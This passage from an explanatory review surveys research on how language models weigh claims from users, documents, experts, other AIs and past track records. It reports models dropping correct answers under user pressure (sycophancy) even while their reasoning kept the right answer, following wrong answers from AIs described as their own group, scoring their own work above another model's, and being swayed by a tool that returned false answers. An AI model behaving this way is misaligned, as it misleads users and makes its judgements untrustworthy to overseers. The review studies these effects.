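The order of the claims had a larger effect than their labels. The researchers divided the total influence on each answer among the model's own knowledge, the user and the document. When the user's claim came last, just before the question, the user's median share on the commonsense questions was 29% and the document's was 22%. When the document came last, the user's share fell to 20% and the document's rose to 36%. The mathematics results followed the same pattern. If this carries over to agents, they would tend to give more weight to tool results, which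 usually arrive after the user's request.

When the user and the document contradicted each other, their effects largely cancelled. On commonsense questions, unopposed wrong claims reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 7.3 bits, a factor of about 160. When one claim was right and the other wrong, the models' confidence in the right answer changed little on average.

Li and colleagues also told Qwen3-8B to answer only from its own knowledge and to ignore users and documents. In reasoning mode, it then kept 57% of its right answers when the outside claim was wrong, up from 45%, but it still abandoned more than four in ten.

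No prompt in the study attributed a claim to an AI. GPT-4o wrote the natural-sounding claims, so the models were deferring to AI-written text, but the prompts attributed it to users and documents. All 27 models also predate the current generation.

### Verified sources and expert users

Newer models can show a much larger gap when the source sounds authoritative. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, trivia questions and let them answer in their own words. One version of the prompt attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". In another, the user said "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" followed by the same wrong answer.

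With the verified source, seven of the eight models gave wrong answers to 45% to 88% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. Most models switched to the wrong answer less often when it came from the user. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and neither made Gemini 3.1 Pro more likely to give the wrong answer.

These prompts differ in confidence as well as in speaker, because the user is only "pretty sure". A better-matched version quoted the same claim and attributed it to either a verified expert source or the user. The gap was still 20 percentage points in Qwen3.5, 34 in OLMo-3.1 and 50 in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. But the source still had a credential that the user lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being a document from the effect of being an expert. When Kumar and Chopra varied how authoritative the source sounded, hedged suggestions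 caused the fewest changes in all five open models and verified sources caused the most.

Kumar and Chopra also tested whether agreeing with users and deferring to sources depend on the same internal process. For each kind of prompt, they averaged the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and subtracted the average for prompts with no endorsement. The difference gives a direction *v*, scaled to length 1. Removing that direction from the activity *h* while the model runs gives

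$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If one process caused both behaviours, removing either direction should reduce both by similar amounts. The table shows the change in the rate of agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Source gave the wrong answer | User gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
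| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user direction mainly affected agreement with users, and removing the source direction mainly affected deference to sources. In OLMo-3.1, however, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. Removing the user direction left most deference to sources in place in all three models. This suggests that training a model to resist users' mistakes may do little to help it resist mistakes in search results.

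It is unclear whether the models gave the verified source too much weight, because the prompts didn't say how reliable it was or what "verified" meant, and the models had no way to check. A real document can also describe itself as verified.

### How far current models give in to users

Users still influence recent models considerably, but how much depends greatly on what they say. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models on 240 short moral vignettes. Each prompt contained the model's own earlier verdict, followed in all but the control prompt by a line from the user. The user either asserted the opposite verdict or challenged the answer without offering another.

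When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 25 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by only 3 points and Claude Opus 5 hardly at all. The ranking was different under a mild challenge, which moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 15 points but GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 by less than 5. Across ten models, the average rank correlation between the effects of the two kinds of pressure was −0.01.

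A challenge such as "are you sure?" gives the model no alternative answer to adopt. A model that changes its answer in response may be treating the question as a sign that it made a mistake, or its answers may simply be unstable. Such tests are therefore weak evidence of how much weight the model would give to a definite claim from a user.

An opposing opinion also has a much larger effect when the model is uncertain. Huang and Zhang first sampled each model's verdict on each vignette 21 times. The opinion's effect was about 40 points larger on vignettes where those verdicts were substantially split than on vignettes where all 21 agreed. This is broadly consistent with Bayes' rule, since the same evidence should change an uncertain answer more often than a confident one. Yet the opinion still moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points on the vignettes where its verdict had never varied.

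Moral vignettes have no agreed right answers, so the researchers also used arithmetic problems. Two models changed their answers for different reasons. Under most kinds of pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% in the control, and at least 84% of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

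A single line from the user may understate what happens in a long conversation. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who believes something false and keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. On questions with a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the falsehood in 25% of conversations within 5 turns and in 65% within 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 51% to 97%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 42% to 74%. (These figures include the 2% to 6% of questions on which the models failed to state the correct position at the start.)

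Each conversation ended at the first endorsement, so the totals could only grow with more turns. A constant 4% chance of giving in at each turn would produce 64% after 25 turns, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Terra. The results show that a persistent user often succeeds eventually, but not that every model becomes easier to persuade as the conversation goes on. Where the researchers could read the model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the turns where the model gave in. A changed answer may therefore reflect a choice to agree with the user more than a change in what the model would otherwise conclude.

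Instructions can reduce sycophancy considerably. In *FIGS* (2026), another test of conversations over several turns, Claude Fable 5.1 gave sycophantic replies in 49% of cases with an ordinary prompt and 7% with a prompt that emphasised facts. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell from 64% to 7%.

### Which documents win

When documents contradict one another, models tend to favour those attributed to institutions. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, building or other entity. For example, the tables might give different nationalities for the same woman. The models couldn't know the answer from training, and the two values were equally plausible. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

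Every model favoured a table with a source over one without. None of the sources was an AI. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, followed by named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

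Models' answers about credibility do not always match these preferences. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Most models also chose one of the two values, although the tables alone gave them no basis for choosing and they could have replied that the question had no answer.

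Repetition could reverse the ranking. When two social media users each supplied the same table, all models preferred it to the government's, with an average shift of 34 points. The shift was 30 points when one user's table appeared twice in the prompt, but only 6 points when the table appeared once and both users were named as its sources. The models thus responded mainly to how often the text appeared and much less to how many people supported it.

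This is nearly the opposite of what the evidence warrants, since repeating the table adds no information, whereas a second independent source does, even if the prompt prints the table only once. Asking models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success fine-tuning the small model Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combining this fine-tuning with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

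In a large medical study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues (2026) also found that models accept more false claims from official-looking text. They used real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, describes a note recommending cold milk for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Several models accepted this as ordinary medical advice.

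Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the 20 models in the study accepted false claims almost 47% of the time in discharge notes and 9% of the time in the Reddit material. (Mount Sinai's announcement gives the number of models as nine.) But the two sources also contained different kinds of claims. The Reddit material contained common health myths, which have often been publicly corrected, and models may have seen those corrections in training. The researchers had just invented the false recommendations in the discharge notes and placed them among genuine clinical details. To separate the effect of the source from that of the claim, researchers would need to put the same false advice in both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

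## Does a model believe a claim more or less when told that an AI wrote it?

The prompts compared so far attributed claims to users, documents, newspapers and governments. When a prompt attributes a claim to an AI, the claim's influence depends on which source the AI is compared with. Models follow other AIs much less than they follow experts, and about as readily as they follow a user's friends. They follow AIs slightly more than they follow ordinary humans if the prompt describes the AIs as the model's own group. When a model judges a text it can read for itself, an authorship label often has little effect, but it has a large effect on judgements of literary style.

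### Experts, friends and other LLMs

Bajaj and Tiganj compared AI and expert labels directly. They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 900 yes/no questions, 300 each on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. The prompts attributed an answer to a group of one, three, five or nine friends, experts or LLMs. A typical line read "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". It gave no reasons for the answer, only the group's label and size.

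The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had all given it. For comparison, it also shows how often they were wrong when answering alone, as a range across the four models.

| Questions | Wrong alone | Nine LLMs wrong | Nine experts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

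With the models' own errors subtracted, as before, the LLMs added about 5 points to the error rate on reading comprehension and the experts about 25. On the reasoning questions, the LLMs added 4 to 12 points and the experts at least 27. The models' own error rates vary too much on the moral questions to show how many errors the LLMs added.

Nine friends had almost the same effect as nine LLMs, within about two points on all three kinds of question. These counts show no detectable effect of a source being human, though expertise made a large difference.

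Llama's probabilities do shift more toward wrong answers from LLMs than toward wrong answers from friends. When nine sources gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the log-odds of that answer rose by 7.97 for experts, 3.70 for LLMs and 2.31 for friends.

These shifts also give a rough idea of whether Llama trusted the LLMs too much. By Bayes' rule, a shift of 3.70 is appropriate for nine independent advisers who are each right 60% of the time. But LLMs are not independent. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and if the same ratio applies here, a shift of 3.70 is appropriate for advisers who are each right about 84% of the time. The four models in this experiment scored 88% to 90% on the same questions when answering alone. So if the LLMs' errors were unrelated to Llama's own, Llama gave them roughly the weight that typical models would deserve, or a little less.

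In a second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj gave the models opposite answers from one human and one LLM, each right in half of the trials. When the human was a friend, the models changed about 4% of their answers to the factual questions and 10% to the moral ones. Most of these changes went towards the LLM's answer: 60% on reading, 62% on reasoning and 72% on moral judgement. When the human was an expert, 91%, 95% and 81% of the changes went towards the expert's answer.

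The preference for the LLM over the friend is based on few cases. On the reading questions, only 98 of 2,400 answers changed. The order of the claims may also have contributed, since Li and colleagues found that the later of two claims tends to have more influence. In the published example, the human's answer comes before the LLM's, and the researchers don't list order among the things they varied. Order can't explain the preference for experts, though, because the expert's answer also came first.

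Llama's probabilities again favoured the LLM over the friend. The log-odds moved 2.48 towards the LLM's wrong answer when the friend was right, and 0.09 towards the friend's wrong answer when the LLM was right. Seeing a disagreement may reduce a model's confidence in the right answer whoever gives it. Averaging the two cases cancels this effect and leaves a shift of about 1.2 towards the LLM.

A model can give another AI's claims too much weight even when it gives them less weight than an expert's. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B gave opposing advice from "another LLM" more than twice the weight that the adviser's stated accuracy justified.

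### When the other AIs are "like you"

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that models follow AIs more than they follow humans. They adapted the conformity experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951. Asch's participants compared the lengths of lines after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the group about 32% of the time.

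The new version tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including a text version of the line test, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. It then saw the same question with answers from seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. To test the effect of AI and human labels, the researchers told the model that it was an AI assistant in a group study and added, "Some participants are AI assistants like you; others are human participants." They labeled each participant's answer as coming from an AI or a human.

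Without any labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 17.4% when the other participants were labelled as AIs and 11.8% when they were labelled as humans. Soffer and colleagues point out that models may assume unnamed participants in a study are human, so the unlabelled condition may not be neutral. The human rate doesn't differ significantly from the unlabelled one, but that doesn't necessarily mean models are indifferent to humans. Comparing the AI and human rates directly avoids this problem and gives a gap of 5.6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 7.8.

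This gap could mean that models trust AIs because they are AIs, or that they favour any group they belong to. Two further sets of labels help separate these explanations. In one, the researchers assigned the model to "Group Blue" and the other participants to blue or green, without giving the colours any meaning. In the other, they told the model its real family, such as Llama, and labelled the others as members of that family or as GPT models. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, and the last column gives the gap when they reasoned step by step before answering.

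| Groups in the prompt | Own group wrong | Other group wrong | Gap | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| AIs and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 | 0.8 |

The results fit an explanation based on group membership better than one based on trust in AIs. GPT models are AIs too, yet the tested models followed them less often than they followed humans. A colour with no meaning produced a gap more than twice as large as the gap between AIs and humans. Swapping the colours changed the results by less than a point.

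Labelling outsiders as human lowered conformity by only 1.4 points compared with the unlabelled condition, while the GPT label lowered it by 6.4 and the other colour by 9.1. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to take human input seriously may protect humans from the usual penalty for outsiders. The results don't show whether this is the reason, or whether the models assumed that unlabelled participants were human.

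A better test of the AI label would mark the other participants as AIs or humans without the sentence about the model's own group. Soffer and colleagues ran such a test only for a different label, describing the others as AI systems with or without a safety credential, such as an external audit, without saying whether the model itself had one. The models followed wrong answers from systems with the credential 19.6% of the time, and from those without it 6.2% of the time. This 13.4-point gap is more than twice the gap between AIs and humans, although a safety audit is not evidence that a system can answer science questions. How a prompt describes an AI may therefore affect deference more than whether the source is an AI.

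Labels also changed the effect of a single dissenter. In Asch's experiments, one other person who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But when Soffer and colleagues placed one correct human among six wrong AIs, conformity rose from 17.4% to 20.0%. A correct AI in the same position left it almost unchanged at 16.9%. When the labels were colours, a correct green participant among wrong blue ones raised conformity more, from 16.4% to 22.5%.

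The researchers see a risk for teams that mix humans and AIs, for example when a human reviewer objects to a change that several AI reviewers have approved. The evidence for this risk is weak, because the increase of 2.5 points barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance and the researchers didn't correct for the many comparisons they made.

When the models reasoned first, the effect of a human dissenter also reversed, and a correct human among wrong AIs lowered conformity from 8.1% to 6.9%. Reasoning halved conformity in the unlabelled condition too, to 6.7%, and the remaining gap between AIs and humans was no longer significant.

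This experiment could only measure the harm from deference, because the model had always answered correctly on its own and the majority was always wrong. A model that follows AIs more readily might also accept more of their corrections, which would matter when judging whether it defers too much. The 12 models tested, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 series, are well behind the current generation.

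### Judging what an AI wrote

In the experiments above, the model sees a bare answer and has little besides the label to judge it by. When it reads a whole argument or story, it can assess the text itself, so the author's identity should matter less.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with opinions on 24 topics, including lockdowns, healthcare and the sovereignty of Taiwan. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. One condition named no author. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed LLM, or to one of the four models by name.

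Compared with naming no author, naming an LLM as the author lowered average agreement by 0.85 percentage points in Mistral, 0.53 in DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 in Grok 2, but raised it by 0.60 in o3-mini. With so many ratings, differences this small can be statistically significant but matter little in practice. Part of the change comes from naming any author at all, since the label "a person" also lowered agreement slightly in the same three models and raised it by 0.67 points in o3-mini.

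The experiment could detect larger effects. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty fell from 85% to 0% when the author changed from "a person" to "a person from China". In its explanation, the model wrote that a Chinese author would be expected to uphold the One-China principle. Such a rating seems to measure whether an opinion fits its supposed author, so it is poor evidence of whether the model agrees with it.

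More recent models also judged the logic of an argument fairly consistently, whoever was said to have written it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 505 people to rate comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that a practice must be right because it is traditional. The researchers attributed the same comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or named no author.

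People judged fallacious comments much more leniently when the comments were labelled as human-written. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the logical accuracy of these comments 3.35 on average with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. Their ratings of sound comments hardly changed. The labels had a small overall effect on the models' ratings, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Ratings varied far more between models than between labels. For sound comments, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average of 3.59 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 2.85.

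When judging literary style, models showed the opposite pattern and were more sensitive to labels than people were. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage in the same style. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which of two passages matched the style better.

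Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time, so they found the two authors about equally good. With correct labels, they chose it only 29.8% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that GPT-4's passage was labeled as human-written, raised the rate to 64.1%. The same swap changed the human participants' rate by 13.7 points, compared with 34.3 for the models.

Queneau's fame doesn't explain this result. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with plain labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with an "award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. The bias was similar in size in both. In another experiment, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and swapping the labels changed their choices by 25.8 points on average.

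Models released in 2026 can also score work lower when a label attributes it to another AI. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200, and the models then scored these selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the ingredients were ready-made sentences, writing style couldn't reveal which model had chosen them.

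Regardless of who had really made a selection, it scored about 4.9 out of 7 on average when the prompt called it "your own" and about 4.5 when the prompt attributed it to "another language model". All ten models gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Compared with no label, the "own" label raised the average score and the "other" label lowered it. No selections were labelled as human-made, so the result doesn't show a bias against AIs in general. A model that favours its own work over another model's might still favour the other model's work over a human's.

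A model can also rate an answer lower without becoming less likely to adopt it. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, measured both rating and adoption. They gave models a proposed answer and attributed it to the model itself, to another assistant, or to no one. Across 40 model versions, the same answer scored 0.105 points lower on a seven-point scale when it was attributed to another assistant than when it was attributed to the model itself. But in the matched comparison, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels.

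That perfect record left no room for a difference between the labels, so a second test on 60 public reasoning questions is more informative. The models made mistakes on these questions, but when the proposed answer was wrong, their accuracy was similar under both labels. The average difference was between 0.1 and 1.5 points in the three groups of models tested, and none was clearly distinguishable from zero. Studies of ratings are therefore only indirect evidence about deference.

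### Why the results differ

The studies compare the AI label with different alternatives and ask the models to do different things.

| Study | Alternative to the AI label | Task | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj and Tiganj | Experts or friends | Answer a question | Much weaker than experts, similar to friends |
| Soffer and colleagues | Human participants | Answer a question | Stronger, but not clearly so with reasoning |
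| Germani and Spitale | No author or "a person" | Rate agreement with an opinion | Under one point, in either direction |
| Nahar and colleagues | Human, mixed or no author | Rate the logic of a comment | No reliable difference between labels |
| Haverals and Martin | Human author | Choose the better match for a style | Much weaker |
| Chae and colleagues | The model itself | Score story ingredients | Slightly lower scores |

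The two studies of factual answers conflict less than they seem to. The prompts in Bajaj and Tiganj's expert condition use the phrase "domain experts" and never the word "human", so they compare sources with and without a credential. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, the humans had no credentials. Both sets of results fit a ranking with experts at the top and AIs level with, or slightly above, ordinary people. To separate the effect of expertise from that of being human, researchers would have to test four sources with the same wording: a human expert, an ordinary person, an AI with proven expertise and an ordinary AI.

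Group identity may explain why AIs had a clear advantage over humans in one of these studies but were roughly level with friends in the other. Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts didn't describe the LLMs as "like you" or divide the sources into groups. Another possible explanation is that the user's friend seems more trustworthy than an anonymous study participant. Neither experiment can separate the two explanations.

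How many answers a label changes also depends on how certain the model was without it. Swapping the labels in the literary test multiplied the odds of choosing GPT-4's passage by 4.2, which changed many choices because the models were almost evenly split without labels. If an answer instead starts with a probability of 99%, dividing its odds by the same 4.2 leaves its probability at 96%, so the model would still nearly always give it.

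Certainty doesn't explain every difference. The fallacy ratings fell near the middle of their scale, where labels could have moved them in either direction, but they stayed fairly stable. Haverals and Martin's models had to choose between a human and an AI text side by side, which may have drawn attention to the labels. But Chae and colleagues showed one selection at a time and still found a difference of 0.4 points. Perhaps ideas about who is creative affect judgements about stories more, whereas a fallacy is visible on the page. No experiment has yet tested this by giving the same models both tasks with the same labels.

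Newer models are not consistently less sensitive to labels either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were fairly stable in the fallacy test, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the ten judges that favoured their own label. The studies used different tasks, so we can't tell from them how this sensitivity has changed over time. There is better evidence that reasoning before answering matters, because Soffer and colleagues compared the same models with and without it. For a model that reasons first, their 0.8-point gap between AIs and humans is probably a better guide than their 5.6-point gap.

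None of these labels indicated how often the source was right. It may be reasonable to guess that an expert is more reliable than an unnamed LLM, but the label "Group Green" gives no similar reason for distrust. Asking a model directly about trust may also give different results from having it choose based on performance, so *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tests both.

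### The newest models

The preference for credible sources persists in more recent models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly on its own, then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, someone else without credentials (such as a friend), an expert, a reference work, or several independent sources that agreed.

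The models adopted the wrong answer least often when it came from a friend or another person without credentials. They adopted it somewhat more often when it came from the user, and far more often than that when it came from a credible outside source. When the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

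None of these sentences named an AI. In Bajaj and Tiganj's older models, an LLM had about as much influence as a friend. If that still holds, a claim from "another AI" would rank below the user's own opinion. Nobody has tested this on these four models with the same questions and wording. The result might also vary greatly between models. In a related test where half of the suggestions were correct, the choice of model made a much larger difference than the choice of source. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

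Shapira and colleagues did test one kind of machine output. They had the model call a tool named "lookup_answer", which returned the wrong answer, and this was one of the most persuasive sources in the experiment. Most models were nearly as easily persuaded when the user said that a tool had returned the answer, so how the source is described seems to matter more than whether the answer comes through an actual tool call.

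This could make an AI's mistakes more persuasive when nothing in the context shows that an AI wrote them. If the record in Bronder's enterprise plan example were labeled "another model inferred this from an incomplete conversation", the next agent might give it much less weight.

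## Do models learn from a track record whom to trust?

A source's past answers are better evidence of its reliability than a label such as "expert", provided the model can tell which of them were correct. Suppose a source has been right *k* times out of *n*, and every accuracy from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the chance that its next answer is right is

$$\hat r = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

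Nine right answers out of ten give 83%, and five out of ten give 50%. A short perfect record still leaves some doubt, since five out of five gives only 86%.

Recent models are good at using a track record to pick the more accurate of two sources, but less good at working out how much to rely on that source.

### Betting on a human or an algorithm

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson compared the trust that models state with the choices they make after seeing a track record. Eight models available in 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, first rated how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. The prompts didn't include how well either had performed. All eight models rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on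 a 100-point scale.

The models then saw ten predictions from each source beside the actual outcomes. In one task, a cardiologist and an algorithm had predicted which patients had heart disease, and the model had to bet $100 on one of them to get the next case right. One source was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the human was the more accurate one in half the trials.

If one source has nine right answers and the other five, there is about a 97% probability that the first is more accurate, so a model should nearly always bet on it. The 2024 models did this reliably only when the better source was the algorithm. The table shows how often models bet correctly, calculated from the regressions that Bo and colleagues fitted to the bets. Each developer's models include smaller and larger ones.

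| Models | Human was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller 2024 models bet on the algorithm about two-thirds of the time, even though it had performed worse than the human and the models had said they trusted humans more. When both sources were called algorithms, the models had no consistent preference, so the human label probably caused the preference for the algorithm. A prior belief that algorithms forecast better could justify some of this preference, but it would have to outweigh evidence of about 30 to 1 in the human's favor.

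The 2026 rows come from January, when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 series. These models nearly always bet correctly, and the remaining advantage for algorithms was borderline statistically significant. Their stated trust had also changed, with an average gap close to zero. Only GPT-5 showed a significant gap, which favoured the algorithm, but all six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict.

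The preference for algorithms may not extend to other language models, because none of the bets involved a source described as an LLM. When the researchers replaced "algorithm" with "LLM agent" in the 2024 ratings, the models' trust fell further below their trust in humans. The models trusted an "expert algorithm" more than a plain "algorithm".

Feng and colleagues, whose formula for weighting two pieces of advice appeared earlier, gave GPT-4 a much shorter record. In each round, GPT-4 received two predictors' results from the previous round, then combined their new predictions into one of its own. Calling a predictor human lowered its weight by 1.2 to 1.5 points out of 100 compared with giving it no identity, and by 2.5 points when the less accurate predictor came second. Calling it a machine learning model made no significant difference.

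When both predictors were fairly accurate, a predictor also lost 1.3 points for each extra unit of error in the previous round, about as many as it lost for being labeled human. Feng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 penalizes human errors more severely than machine errors, but their regression for the high-error case doesn't support this. For each unit of error, a human lost 0.063 points more than an unidentified predictor, and a machine lost 0.075 more.

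### How far a record reaches

A good record on one kind of question may be weak evidence of reliability on another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested this with two invented villagers who forecast the level of a river every week. Over 20 weeks, one was right 18 times and the other 10 times. By the formula above, their chances of being right next time are 86% and 50%. If a forecast seems 50% likely beforehand, a model should therefore be about 36 percentage points more confident in it when the better forecaster makes it.

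All six models favoured the better forecaster on new river forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured it by 38 points, close to the warranted figure, but GPT-5 did so by only 19 and Llama 3.3 70B by 16.

The two villagers then endorsed natural or spiritual explanations for other local events. For instance, a recurring summer fever might come from the goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the six models gave natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credence when the better forecaster endorsed them. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. The sixth model, Llama, hardly used the track record for either kind of explanation.

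A river forecaster's record should reasonably count for little on questions about spirits, but it is less clear why it should count for so much on fevers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster slightly more extra trust on natural causes than on the river itself, although the record contained only river forecasts. An AI agent with a good record on one task might likewise receive too much trust on a loosely related one.

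### When the sources are other AIs

In both the betting and the river experiments, the prompt showed which past answers were right. Models that work together often see only each other's answers. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *Epistemic Context Learning*. Their prompts list earlier questions and each peer's answers but not the correct answers, so the model must work out who was right. Such a record helps most when the earlier questions are easier to check than the new one.

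The researchers began with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and a history of five questions. They trained small models by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Qwen 2.5 3B then solved 73.0% of the problems in the mathematics test Math500 when it could see the peers' final answers. A copy trained and tested without peers solved 64.9%.

This improvement might have come from the peers' records or just from comparing their new answers. To find out, Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers at test time, so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer and the other gave the right one. A model that relied on the record should do very badly. In another test, both peers were wrong. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on Math500 and on LiveCode, a set of programming questions.

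| Questions | Peers supplied | Normal | Peers swapped | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | Answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Math500 | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| LiveCode | Answers only | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| LiveCode | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |

Swapping the peers lowered accuracy by at most 11 points and once raised it slightly. The model was therefore choosing mainly by the new answers and largely ignoring who had been right before. (The Math500 scores are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests a very small test set. If it had 37 questions, the largest drop amounts to four of them.)

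The collapse when both peers were wrong is much too large to be sampling noise. The copy trained alone solved nearly two-thirds of the Math500 problems, so the model could probably have solved many of them if it had ignored its peers. But one of the two peers had always been right during training, so choosing between their answers was a sound strategy until the test, when both were wrong. The result is good evidence that training can teach a model to stop checking its peers, but weaker evidence about how an ordinary model would treat two peers that always disagree or are both wrong.

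### Judging the peers before seeing their answers

Epistemic Context Learning tries to make the model use the record by splitting its work into two stages:

1. The model sees only the history *H* and writes a profile *B* of how reliable each peer has been. It can't yet see the new question, so it can't judge the peers by how plausible their new answers look.
2. The profile replaces the history. The model now sees the new question *Q* and the peers' new answers *R*, and gives its own answer *Y*.

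If *f* stands for the model, the two stages are

$$B = f(H), \qquad Y = f(B, Q, R)$$

In the full version of the training, the model must name the most trustworthy peer at the end of the first stage. It receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The second stage has a separate reward for a correct final answer.

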